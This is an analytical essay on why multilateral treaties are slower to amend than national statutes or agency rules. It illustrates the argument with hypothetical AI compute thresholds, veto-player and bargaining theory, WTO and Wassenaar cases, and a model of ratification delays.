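# Why international treaties are harder to revise than domestic regulation, and what follows for AI rules

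## How a treaty is changed and how a national rule is changed

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Multilateral treaties have more than two parties, sometimes well over a hundred. A party is a state, or an organisation such as the European Union, that has consented to a treaty and for which that treaty is in force. Domestic regulation is the law that a single state makes for itself. Some of it consists of statutes, which a legislature passes, and much of the rest of agency rules, which an executive body makes under powers that a statute gives it. (The European Union's nearest equivalent to an agency rule is the delegated act, which the European Commission makes under powers in EU legislation.)

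Treaties are generally considered harder to revise than national rules. Changing a treaty usually requires many governments to agree and then approval within each country, whereas a single state can change its own statute whenever its legislature has the votes. This difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI rules often depend on technical quantities, and a figure that made sense when diplomats agreed on it may be useless a few years later.

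Suppose sixty states conclude a treaty that requires each of them to inspect any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The threshold turns out to be too low. Thousands of harmless models exceed it, leaving inspectors no time for the few dangerous ones, and it should have been set at 10²⁶. Now suppose instead that there is no treaty, and that one country has set the same 10²⁴ threshold in its own law and discovered the same mistake.

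### Amending a treaty

An amendment is a formal change to the text of a treaty or its annexes. Most modern treaties contain a clause on how to make one, and the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* describes the usual steps. A party proposes new wording, which the secretariat, the permanent staff that serve the treaty, normally circulates. The parties then adopt the text at a conference, or a smaller body adopts it for them. Adoption fixes the wording but does not make it binding. Each government must then deposit an instrument of ratification, often after a vote in its parliament, with the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's papers. ("Acceptance" and "approval" have the same effect as ratification.) Once enough governments have done this, the amendment enters into force, which means it becomes binding, either on every party or only on those that accepted it, depending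 on the treaty.

Suppose the computing treaty borrows its amendment clause from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, one of the models in the United Nations' drafting manual, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties*. The secretariat must send the proposed text to all sixty parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties first try for consensus, which means adopting the text without a vote because nobody formally objects. They may vote only if that fails, and three-fourths of those present and voting must then be in favour. The amendment enters into force on the ninetieth day after the forty-fifth ratification arrives, and only for the parties that have ratified. The two fixed waiting periods alone come to about nine months, not counting the time needed for negotiation and parliamentary debate.

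Other amendment clauses are stricter. Under the 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict, the UN Secretary-General calls an amendment conference only if a third of the parties ask for one within four months, and the General Assembly must then approve any amendment the conference adopts. Amendment procedures fall into four broad types, which differ in how far one reluctant party can hold up the rest.

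An amendment can also become harder to pass while it waits, because the number of ratifications it needs can grow as more states join the treaty. When a treaty requires ratification by a proportion of its parties, the United Nations Secretary-General, who is depositary for many treaties, counts the current parties rather than those at the time the amendment was adopted. The United Nations has used this method since at least 1973. If twenty more states join the computing treaty in the meantime, the amendment needs sixty ratifications instead of forty-five.

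### The default rules

If a treaty has no amendment clause, the default rules for changing it are Articles 39 to 41 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets out general law on how states make, apply and end treaties. States adopted the convention in 1969, it entered into force in 1980, and the United Nations lists 119 parties.

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to be amended "by agreement between the parties". The word "all" was left out deliberately. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains in its commentary that treaties had acquired so many parties that waiting for every one to agree had become "virtually impossible", and that states had long been bringing amendments into force only between those that accepted them. The 1906 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers,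 for instance, replaced its 1864 predecessor only between the states that ratified the new text. The Commission thought that ending a treaty must still require every party's consent, because it deprives every party of its rights.

The ordinary rules of treaty-making apply to the amending agreement. A conference adopts it by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. It enters into force as its text provides. If the negotiating states do not settle how it enters into force, it does so only when all of them have consented.

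Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone proposing an amendment for all the parties to notify every state that has consented to the treaty. Each of those states may help decide what to do about the proposal and take part in negotiating any amendment. The International Law Commission acknowledged that groups of states had often amended treaties without involving the others, but it insisted that the right to take part follows from the duty to perform a treaty in good faith.

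The same article protects those who stay out. An amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. Between two parties that have both accepted, the new text governs. Between two that have not, or between one that has and one that has not, the old text continues. (A state that joins the treaty after the amendment is in force counts as a party to the new text, unless it says otherwise, and also to the old text in its dealings with parties outside the amendment.)

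Sixty parties make 1,770 pairs of states. If forty-five parties accept the new threshold of 10²⁶, it governs the 990 pairs among them, and 10²⁴ still governs the other 780, or 44 per cent. A state that has accepted 10²⁶ still owes the fifteen that have not accepted it inspections from 10²⁴ upwards, and it cannot inspect a model for some treaty partners and not for others. So on a strict reading, it gains no relief until all fifteen accept the change or agree not to complain. If the original threshold had been too high, the forty-five could have begun inspecting more models, because doing more than the treaty requires does not breach it. Partial amendment therefore works far better for tightening a rule than for loosening one.

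Article 41 lets two or more parties modify the treaty between themselves alone if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids it, they may still do so provided that the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties and does not concern a provision on which the purpose of the whole treaty depends. They must tell the other parties in advance. The International Law Commission gave disarmament treaties as an example where a change to the substance would fail this test. A limit on computing that each state accepts because the others accept it looks much the same, so ten states probably could not use Article 41 to raise the threshold among themselves.

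### Changing a statute or an agency rule

In the United States, the national version of the threshold could be set in either of two places. If Congress wrote 10²⁴ into a statute, only another statute can replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the process. A member introduces a bill, and a committee chair decides whether the committee will consider it, since committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. The committee debates changes and reports the bill to its chamber by majority vote. A majority can pass it fairly quickly in the House of Representatives. In the Senate, no rule lets a bare majority end debate on most questions, so a contested bill usually needs the support of three-fifths. Both chambers must pass identical text. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign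 or veto the bill, and Congress rarely overrides a veto. A bill that has not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

Amending a national statute is neither quick nor certain, and many errors stay in statutes for years. But everyone who must agree to the change works in one capital, and once the new statute takes effect, it applies to everyone the old one covered, including companies that preferred the old text.

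Congress might instead have told an agency to choose the number. Such delegation lets legislators focus on "big picture" issues and leave the technical detail to others (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The agency may then change the number itself, within the limits of the power it holds. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it publishes a notice of the proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and publishes the final rule with its reasons at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. The Act sets no minimum comment period, though courts ask whether the opportunity to comment was adequate. Amending or repealing a rule generally takes the same procedure as making it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents have since required agencies to analyse the effects of a rule and its alternatives, as Dudley notes in *Happy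 80th Birthday APA* (2026). Anyone with standing to sue can ask a federal court to review the agency's action, and the court can set the rule aside if the agency skipped a step or gave poor reasons (Congressional Research Service, *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, 2025).

Agencies can sometimes change rules faster. A rule that "relieves a restriction" need not wait out the thirty days, so the agency in the example could raise its threshold effective on publication. An agency with good cause, such as an emergency, can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and take comments afterward, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes. Courts read the good cause exception narrowly. For changes that people are unlikely to oppose, agencies use direct final rules, which take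 effect on a set date unless someone submits an adverse comment. One objector can therefore stop a direct final rule, much as one party can block a treaty change that requires consensus, but the agency can still adopt the change later through the ordinary procedure.

Being able to change a national rule quickly is of little use to a state that has ratified the treaty and copied its threshold into national law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The agency could still raise the threshold, but doing so would put the country in breach.

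### What counts as an error

A rule contains an error when it fails to serve the purpose its makers shared. It may be mistaken from the start. For example, negotiators might set a threshold of 10²⁴ operations because they believe hardly any harmless models need that many, when hundreds already do. A rule may also work at first and then become outdated, as when cheaper chips lead ordinary business software to exceed the threshold five years later. Or it may be badly drafted. A typist might enter 10²⁴ when everyone meant 10²⁶, or the text might not specify whether to count the computing used to adapt a finished model.

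The Vienna Convention has a rough counterpart for each of these, but only Article 79 provides for correcting the text. Under Article 48, a state that relied on a mistaken fact may invoke the mistake to invalidate its consent, if the fact was essential to that consent and the state neither helped to cause the mistake nor had warning of it. Article 62 makes a fundamental change of circumstances a ground for leaving or ending a treaty, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Growth in computing power is about the most widely foreseen change in the field, so a plea based on it would probably fail. Under Article 79, the depositary notifies the states concerned of an error in the text, sets a time limit for objections, and makes the correction if nobody objects. This would fix the typist's 10²⁴ but would not settle how to count adapted models, because states that read the words differently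 would not agree that there was an error.

The difficulty of changing a treaty is not a defect when a state merely dislikes a rule that is working. Suppose a threshold of 10²⁴ catches exactly the models the parties worried about, but one government wants to raise it to 10²⁷ because inspections cost its largest AI company money. The other states signed the treaty so that no single government could undo what they had agreed.

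A government that dislikes a rule will usually call it a mistake, whatever its actual motive. A rule is a mistake if the parties, had they known the facts, would have written a different one for the purpose they had at the time. Even then, a majority may not be willing to change it. A state with no large AI developers, for example, loses little from a threshold that is too low and may welcome the burden on its competitors.

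### Correction time

Correction time starts when someone responsible for a rule recognises an error in it and ends when a corrected rule binds those who matter. It excludes the years before anyone notices the error, because an error can go unnoticed just as easily in a statute. Correction time has five stages.

| Stage | Threshold in the treaty | Threshold in national law | What lengthens the stage in a treaty |
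|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The inspectors' finding spreads until governments accept it | Legislators or the agency accept the finding | A secretariat that keeps bad news to itself |
| Proposal | A party submits 10²⁶ and the secretariat circulates it | A member introduces a bill, or the agency publishes a notice | Reopening cost; a secretariat that discourages proposals |
| Adoption | The parties settle the new text | Congress passes a bill and the President signs, or the agency issues a final rule | Consensus and unanimity rules; reopening cost |
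| Ratification | Forty-five governments deposit instruments | No such stage | Approval inside each state |
| Coverage | The other fifteen accept | No such stage, though a court may strike down an agency rule | Missing ratifications; rights to stay outside an amendment |

Renegotiating a settled text takes resources and carries risks for the parties. This lengthens two stages of revision, because it can deter a government from proposing a change and, if one does, can lead the others to raise old grievances at the conference. Secretariat staff can shorten some stages by collecting evidence and drafting proposals, or lengthen the same stages by being obstructive. A unanimity rule, which requires every party to agree, mostly slows adoption, but some treaties also apply it to ratification, and then the change cannot take effect until the slowest parliament has approved it.

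Making one stage easier can also make another harder. A procedure that lets a majority adopt an amendment over the objections of a few parties saves time at adoption, but much of that gain may be lost at coverage if those parties do not accept the amendment. Parties sometimes avoid the whole sequence by reinterpreting the existing text or withdrawing from the treaty.

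## How consensus and unanimity rules protect an existing text

When one objection is enough to stop an amendment, every party to a treaty holds a veto. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of how vetoes keep existing rules in place, mainly in order to compare national governments. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change. Under a unanimity rule, each party to a treaty is a veto player. (Ratification adds parliaments and others inside each state.)

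In the theory, each veto player has a preferred policy and likes other policies less the farther they lie from it. An alternative can replace the existing rule only if every veto player likes it better. Tsebelis calls the set of such alternatives the winset of the status quo and uses its size to measure how easily a rule can change. Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because any change acceptable to six governments is also acceptable to any five of them. Moving veto players farther apart along the same line never enlarges it either, and usually shrinks it.

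If the winset is empty, the existing rule stays. Tsebelis and Nardi (2014) describe the "core" of a political system as the set of points that a given majority procedure cannot overturn. The unanimity core, its equivalent under a unanimity rule, contains every existing rule that cannot change without making at least one veto player worse off.

### Five states and one cap

Suppose five states have a treaty that caps the computing used to train any one AI model. Their preferred caps are 10 to the power 24, 24.5, 25, 25.5 and 26 operations, and the treaty's cap is 10 to the power 25.2, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵. Each state prefers a cap whose exponent is closer to that of its own preferred cap.

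Three states want a cap below the current 25.2, and two want one above it. Any change would make at least one of them worse off, so no change can pass under a unanimity rule. The same would be true of any other cap from 24 to 26, a range called the unanimity core.

New evidence then shows that models near the cap are safer than the negotiators believed. Every state raises its preferred cap by 0.5, roughly a threefold increase in computing, so the five now want 24.5, 25, 25.5, 26 and 26.5. All five agree on which way the evidence points, and three want a cap above 25.2, so a majority could raise it. A unanimity rule would block the change, because the states at 24.5 and 25 still find 25.2 too high. All five want a higher cap only when the shift exceeds 1.2, a sixteenfold increase.

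| Rule for changing the cap | States that must agree | Upward shift needed to raise it | Downward shift needed to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 of 5 | More than 0.2 (1.6-fold) | None, since three already want it lower |
| Three-fourths | 4 of 5 | More than 0.7 (5-fold) | More than 0.3 (2-fold) |
| Unanimity | 5 of 5 | More than 1.2 (16-fold) | More than 0.8 (6-fold) |

Even after the shift passes 1.2, unanimity allows only a small correction at first. If the shift is 1.3, the most cautious state wants a cap of 25.3 and would refuse anything above 25.4, because the existing cap of 25.2 would be closer to its preference. The median state wants 26.3, which allows nearly eight times as much computing as 25.4. Tsebelis notes that when changing a rule is costly, players will not bother with changes that make little difference. The five governments might well decide that moving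 from 25.2 to 25.4 is not worth a conference, and leave the cap alone until the error is much larger.

The cap is hard to change mainly because the states' preferences are so spread out. Had the same five states wanted caps between 25 and 25.4, a shift of just over 0.2 would have been enough for unanimity. The number of states matters less. The states at 24.5, 25 and 25.5 could all give up their vetoes without making the cap any easier to change, because any proposal that satisfies the states at both ends satisfies them too. In the terms used in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), the states at the ends "absorb" the ones between. Another 185 states that wanted caps between 24 and 26 could join the treaty without shrinking the winset.

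New members will probably widen the range of caps that states prefer. If states' preferred caps fell at random between 23 and 27, the distance from lowest to highest would average 2.7 for five states, 3.6 for twenty and just under 4 for 190. On these assumptions, going from five members to twenty makes revision harder by much more than going from twenty to 190.

### The price of consent

A change that would benefit every party can still fail if the parties cannot agree on how to share the benefit. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider how a rational person would choose a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up.

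A person choosing a group's decision rule faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the expected losses from decisions that other people make for the group. They fall as the number of people who must agree rises, and they reach zero under unanimity, because nobody has to accept a loss. Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, and they rise with the number who must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two. For most purposes that rule requires less than unanimity, but when a decision could take away established rights, such as property rights, people may reasonably insist on something close to unanimity. A government deciding whether to let other governments limit its AI industry is in much the same position.

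Decision costs rise most steeply as the voting rule approaches unanimity, under which each voter "has a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)". Suppose that correcting the threshold in the sixty-state inspection treaty would save the parties $600 million a year between them. If all sixty must agree, each can refuse until it gets most of that sum in aid or trade concessions. If forty-five are enough, the others can replace a government that asks for too much with one of the remaining fifteen.

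*The Costs of Decision-Making*, by Buchanan and Tullock, describes a zoning rule in some American towns that lets a fifth of the neighbouring owners block a change in the use of a plot. A developer needs the consent of 80 per cent of them, which is much easier to get than unanimous consent. An owner who refuses reasonable compensation may find too few others willing to join the protest, and end up with nothing.

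The book is less clear about how such bargaining ends. One chapter suggests that in a large group under unanimity, agreement "would normally be almost impossible". The other argues that rational bargainers will eventually reach a deal that captures every mutual gain, after wasting much effort. For a treaty on a fast-moving technology, a late deal may be no more useful than none, since a threshold corrected after eight years of bargaining may be wrong again by then.

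Buchanan and Tullock also observe that parties bargain less fiercely when less is at stake. If parties adjust a threshold slightly every year, each veto holder has little to gain by holding out. This is in tension with Tsebelis's point about the burden of making changes, because small adjustments are worth making only if the procedure is easy.

Their most discouraging observation is that groups whose members differ sharply have the most trouble reaching unanimous agreement, but may refuse any other rule because their members also have the most to fear from being outvoted. An AI treaty that included both the United States and China would have this problem.

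### What large numbers do

If each state independently agrees to an amendment with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them agree is 0.98 for two states, 0.82 for twenty, and 0.15 for 190. This calculation is a common way to explain why large treaties are hard to change, but states do not decide independently, so the actual probability depends heavily on how they influence one another.

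Many governments follow an ally or a regional group, which makes agreement more likely. If the 190 states moved in ten blocs, each with a 0.99 probability of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would be 0.90. One objection is still enough to block the amendment, and it can be harder to reverse once other governments have followed the objector.

Pressure and side payments can get a reluctant state to agree. In the five-state example after the shift of 0.5, suppose all five states also want one extra inspection a year and value it as much as half a unit on the cap. A proposal on the cap alone would fail, while a package that includes the inspection could raise the cap to just under 25.7 and leave every state better off. But rewarding objectors gives other governments a reason to object. A state that would have agreed for nothing may wait to see what it can get for its consent, and the 0.99 then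 falls.

Unanimity can be less likely when states have opposed interests than when they decide independently. If each of 190 states refuses one proposal in a hundred, each proposal meets an average of 1.9 refusals. If every proposal hurts a different state or two, then every proposal fails, even though each government accepts 99 per cent of them. The chance of unanimity could therefore be anything from zero to 0.99. It is near the top of that range for corrections of errors that hurt everyone, such as a misplaced digit, and near the bottom for changes that shift burdens from one group of states to another.

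### Consensus and the possibility of a vote

Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity because only a formal objection can stop it. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), for instance, the objection must come from a member present at the meeting. A delegation that is absent, or that stays silent because it is undecided or mildly opposed, does not block the decision. Under a unanimity rule it would, so a proposal would fail if thirty of 190 governments never replied to the secretariat's letters.

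Objecting in front of everyone else also has consequences, and some governments can bear them better than others. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) uses this point to dispute the idea that consensus treats members as equals. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) goes further, arguing that powerful states sometimes use leverage from outside the rules to weight the bargaining invisibly, so the agreed outcome may leave some members worse off. A consensus therefore shows that no member thought it worthwhile to object, but it doesn't show that every member gained.

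The effect of a consensus rule also depends on what happens if consensus fails. Suppose that the five states, after the shift of 0.5, must try for consensus but may then decide by simple majority. Three of them can raise the cap from 25.2 to 25.5, the median state's preferred figure. The states at 24.5 and 25 would prefer 25.4 to 25.5, and the other three may accept that to avoid a vote that would cause resentment and perhaps reduce the number of ratifications. The cap then rises by consensus, but only because a vote was possible. If a vote needed three-fourths, as under the ozone convention's amendment clause, the three states would be one vote short, so they could not threaten to outvote the others and the cap would stay at 25.2.

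The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gives some evidence that this matters in practice. Its treaties already allowed ministers to decide many questions by qualified majority, but under a political understanding called the Luxembourg compromise they decided by unanimity. In 1987 the Single European Act brought majority voting into real use. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, as Tsebelis recounts, and the single market was complete within five years. The case does not isolate the effect of the voting rule, since governments gave up their vetoes partly because they wanted a single market. But they had wanted one for some time, and had moved much more slowly while each could block the rest.

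Some statistical studies find that the difficulty of a national constitution's amendment procedure has no effect on how often the constitution changes. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, argues that those studies use the wrong variables and methods.

### The World Trade Organization

The WTO administers the main global trade agreements, and its 166 members decide nearly everything by consensus, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO’s consensus-based decision-making process work?* Its founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, does not require this, but members almost never vote. The general rule is that if they cannot reach consensus, they vote, with one vote each. For an amendment, the members' ministers must seek consensus for at least ninety days, after which a two-thirds majority can send the text to governments for acceptance, according to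 *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026).

Governments have some reason to avoid forcing votes. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* notes that outvoting a third of the states at a negotiation risks reducing the number that later ratify. A government that wins one vote may also lose the next. The article proposes keeping a "visible shadow of a vote" as a last resort, rather than voting often, so that members block decisions only when important interests are at stake.

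Consensus has not stopped all rule-making. Members concluded an agreement on customs procedures in 2013 and, after about two decades of talks, one on fisheries subsidies in 2022. According to Third World Network, they adopted a further decision on fisheries subsidies at their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. But Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported that the conference ended without a general declaration and without agreement on agriculture or on reform of the organisation.

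The conference also failed to renew a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. Members had kept the ban in place since 1998, and it expired on 30 March 2026. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) called this the meeting's most consequential outcome. The United States wanted a long or permanent extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). If both governments preferred a short extension to none, this was the kind of bargaining failure that Buchanan and Tullock describe. If the United States preferred no ban to a two-year one, no extension could have satisfied both. Outsiders can rarely tell which was the case, because negotiators have good reason to hide what they would settle for.

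A consensus rule protects whatever happens if members do not reach a decision. Tsebelis prefers the term "default solution" to "status quo" because doing nothing does not always preserve the existing rule. The ban lapsed unless members renewed it, so blocking a decision ended it. Had it been permanent until members repealed it, the same disagreement would have kept it in force. Likewise, if a threshold in an AI treaty expired after five years, any party could end it by vetoing its renewal. This would remove a bad threshold but would not guarantee a better one.

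Also in Yaoundé, India blocked an attempt to bring an agreement on investment facilitation into the WTO's legal framework. The agreement would have bound only the states that joined it. Srivastava (2026) argues in *WTO’s MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines* that India's objection helped to defend the consensus-based system, though he warns against India seeming to stand alone. A state may thus veto a change that would not directly harm it, because it wants to keep its veto for later.

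Several governments have proposed weakening the veto. Australia suggested a lighter standard for procedural decisions, and Argentina wanted any member that objects to a partial agreement to give written reasons and show that a vital national interest is at stake. The African Group and India, among others, defended the present text. Naidu examined what each proposal would legally require. An amendment to the consensus rule, or to the rule for adding partial agreements, takes effect only when every member has accepted it, so any one member can block it. Three-fourths of the members can adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty, but they may not use that power to undermine the amendment procedure. Naidu works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, many of which defend the veto, but the requirement that every member accept is plain in the treaty text. Australia also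 suggested that members use the votes they already have, which would not require an amendment. This would not work for partial agreements, which members can add only by consensus.

By October 2026, WTO members were aiming for some kind of result at their next ministerial conference, due in 2028. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) said they were still debating how best to talk about reform after several years with it on their agenda. Some members had meanwhile gone ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce. That October, the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the deposit of that agreement, and the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

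It is hard to say how much of this deadlock the consensus rule causes. WTO members disagree deeply about farm subsidies and industrial policy, and a majority vote would not make the outvoted members comply willingly. Still, a decision rule matters mainly when members disagree, so it is fair to judge the consensus rule by how it works then.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls without a treaty. The controls cover weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree by consensus on lists of items to control, so a single member can block a change. This is true even though the lists do not bind members in international law and no parliament has to ratify a change. Each government puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license.

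For about twenty-five years, members, including Russia, revised the lists almost annually. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, proposals to control newer technologies stalled. Western governments attributed this largely to Russian objections, but the group's discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot check who objected to which item. Several governments then adopted similar controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers and certain equipment for making advanced chips, with a licence exception for countries that had equivalent controls. The EU added comparable items to its common list in 2025.

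The lists became hard to change even though they had no treaty behind them, so their legal form cannot be the cause. The consensus rule alone cannot explain it either, because members had regularly revised the lists under the same rule for decades, with Russia participating. The difference in 2022 was that the members' aims had moved further apart, which makes change harder, as Tsebelis's theory predicts. This is a single case, and a war is an extreme form of divergence. But it suggests that a non-binding AI agreement with a consensus rule could become as hard to change as a treaty if relations between its main members broke down.

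The legal form mattered more for what governments could do next. They could immediately add controls on their own, although separate national controls leave gaps that a common list would close. In July 2026, Chen and Tozzi's *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* still urged the United States to persuade its partners to support controls on chip-making equipment. Parties to a binding treaty can usually adopt stricter controls than it requires too, so the legal form matters mainly when an agreed control is too strict. A Wassenaar member can drop a listed item from its national controls and risk only its partners' anger, whereas a party to a binding treaty that did the same would be in breach.

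## Why an agreed amendment can wait years for ratification

Ratifying an amendment often takes longer than negotiating it. For example, in 1997 the members of the International Labour Organization (ILO) agreed on a way to repeal obsolete labour conventions, but could not use it until 2015. The main way to avoid ratification is tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent.

### From adoption to deposit

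Some amendments are open for signature after adoption. Signing shows that a government intends to ratify, but does not yet bind it to the new text. Officials then translate the amendment if no official version exists in the national language, and government lawyers check whether national law would have to change. In most countries the cabinet sends the text to parliament for a vote. Finally, the government draws up an instrument of ratification and delivers it to the depositary.

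The last step is a formality, but ratification doesn't count without it. For an amendment to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, a country's instrument of ratification must be signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, and an official seal is not enough. The instrument takes effect only when the country deposits it at the United Nations in New York, according to the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*.

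Countries can ratify an amendment quickly, though some take years. In October 2018 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol to modernise Convention 108, its data protection treaty. Mauritius signed and ratified the protocol on the same day, Malta took four months and Monaco took more than six years, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. Moldova signed in February 2023, and its ratifying law dates from 20 March 2026, according to the NCPDP's *Protocol amending Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2026), a notice from the country's data protection authority. Moldova deposited its ratification eight weeks later, so nearly all of the delay came before the law passed.

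Ratification also adds domestic veto players to the international ones. In Israel, Bangladesh and Libya, the government can ratify a treaty on its own (Spilker and Koubi 2016, *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*). Other constitutions require a vote in one or both chambers of the legislature, sometimes by a supermajority. If each of sixty parties needs the consent of its government and two chambers, 180 bodies have to agree.

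Most of those bodies make no difference, because any change that the players with the most extreme preferences accept is also acceptable to the players in between. A parliament matters when it is harder to satisfy than any of the governments. In the example of the five states and one cap, once every government's preferred cap had risen by 1.3, the most cautious government would accept raising the cap from 25.2 to any level up to 25.4. If that country's parliament prefers 25.1, it will reject every increase, and the amendment will fail even though all five governments have agreed to it. A parliament that prefers 26 would not affect the outcome.

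Parliaments can also delay an amendment that no one opposes. Their time is limited, and the budget and the bills that voters care about come first. A minister gets little credit for ratifying a technical amendment, and one more ratification rarely changes when the amendment takes effect. Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and three other EU members signed the Convention 108 protocol on the day it opened for signature, but had still not ratified it by July 2026. EU law already holds them to strict data protection rules, so they probably have few objections to the protocol but see no urgent need to ratify it.

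### A model of the wait

A simple model shows how such delays add up. Suppose each state takes *m* years to ratify on average, and a state that has not yet ratified is equally likely to do so in any coming month, however long it has already waited. (Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time.) If *n* states have yet to ratify, the first ratification takes *m*/*n* years on average. The next takes *m*/(*n* − 1), because one state fewer remains, and so on. The average time until *k* states have ratified is therefore

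*m* × [1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1)]

With an average wait of four years, about 22 per cent of the remaining states ratify each year, and the formula gives these results:

| Parties | Two-thirds ratify after | Three-fourths ratify after | All ratify after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 years | 5.3 years | 14.4 years |
| 60 | 4.3 years | 5.4 years | 18.7 years |
| 190 | 4.4 years | 5.6 years | 23.3 years |

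Ratification by every party takes so long because of the last few states. With twenty parties, the final ratification alone takes four of the 14.4 years, and the final two together take six. If a fixed fraction is enough, the number of parties hardly affects the wait. Two-thirds of the parties to a large treaty will have ratified after about *m* × ln 3, or 1.1 times the average wait, whether there are a hundred parties or two hundred.

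If one state never ratifies, the figure in the last column becomes infinite. With 190 parties, that state adds only about two weeks to the time needed to reach two-thirds. But if 38 of the 190 never ratify, reaching two-thirds takes 7.2 years instead of 4.4, and if 64 never do, the amendment never takes effect.

In June 1999 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved amendments to Convention 108 that every party had to accept before they could take effect. They never did, and under the Council of Europe's *Automatic Processing of Personal Data (Amending Protocol)* (2018) they will lose their purpose if the newer protocol enters into force.

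### Six amendments

The last column of the next table gives the average wait per state at which the formula reproduces each amendment's actual delay.

| Amendment | Adopted | Ratifications needed | Threshold reached | Delay | Average wait that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doha Amendment (greenhouse gases) | December 2012 | 144 of 192 | October 2020 | 7.8 years | 5.7 years |
| TRIPS amendment (medicines) | December 2005 | Two-thirds of WTO members | January 2017 | 11.1 years | 10 years |
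| ILO amendment (obsolete conventions) | June 1997 | Two-thirds of members, including 5 of 10 major industrial states | October 2015 | 18.3 years | 17 years |
| Basel Ban Amendment (hazardous waste) | September 1995 | 66 of 87 | September 2019 | 24.0 years | 17 years |
| Convention 108 protocol (personal data) | Opened October 2018 | 38 of 55 | Not by July 2026 | Over 7.7 years | Over 6.7 years |
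| Kigali Amendment (refrigerant gases) | October 2016 | 20 of 197 | November 2017 | 1.1 years | 10 years |

The model's four-year average wait was optimistic, as all six amendments fit longer waits. The figures are rough because the formula ignores differences between states and the ILO's extra condition about industrial states.

The Doha Amendment set emission targets for richer countries under the Kyoto Protocol for 2013 to 2020. By September 2016, it had 70 of the 144 acceptances it needed (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2016). Five countries accepted it in the final sixteen days, and Nigeria deposited the 144th acceptance with hours to spare (Climate Home News, *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash*, 2020). The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. These five were developing countries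 with no targets under the amendment, so accepting it required almost nothing of them. Their delay is therefore more likely to reflect low priority than opposition.

The TRIPS amendment had deadlines too, but WTO members kept extending them. TRIPS is the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and the amendment lets countries make patented medicines under compulsory licence for export to countries that cannot make their own. A temporary waiver had already allowed this since 2003, so a government lost nothing by leaving the amendment unratified. After six years, about 39 of the required 102 members had accepted it, counting the EU as one, according to New (2011), in *WTO General Council Extends Deadline For TRIPS Health Amendment*. Only Canada and Rwanda had used the waiver, and only once. Still, it made the corrected rule available less than two years after ministers called for a solution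 in November 2001. Making the rule permanent took another thirteen years, until January 2017, according to Miles (2017), in *WTO deal on importing generic medicines comes into force*.

The ILO's amendment seems to have suffered from neglect as well. It allows the organisation's conference to abrogate an obsolete convention by a two-thirds majority. The ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1997) gives an undated count of 73 ratifications, from when the ILO had 175 members. Six of the ten "Members of chief industrial importance" had already ratified, one more than the amendment required. It still lacked enough ratifications from ordinary members, and the number it needed rose as the ILO grew.

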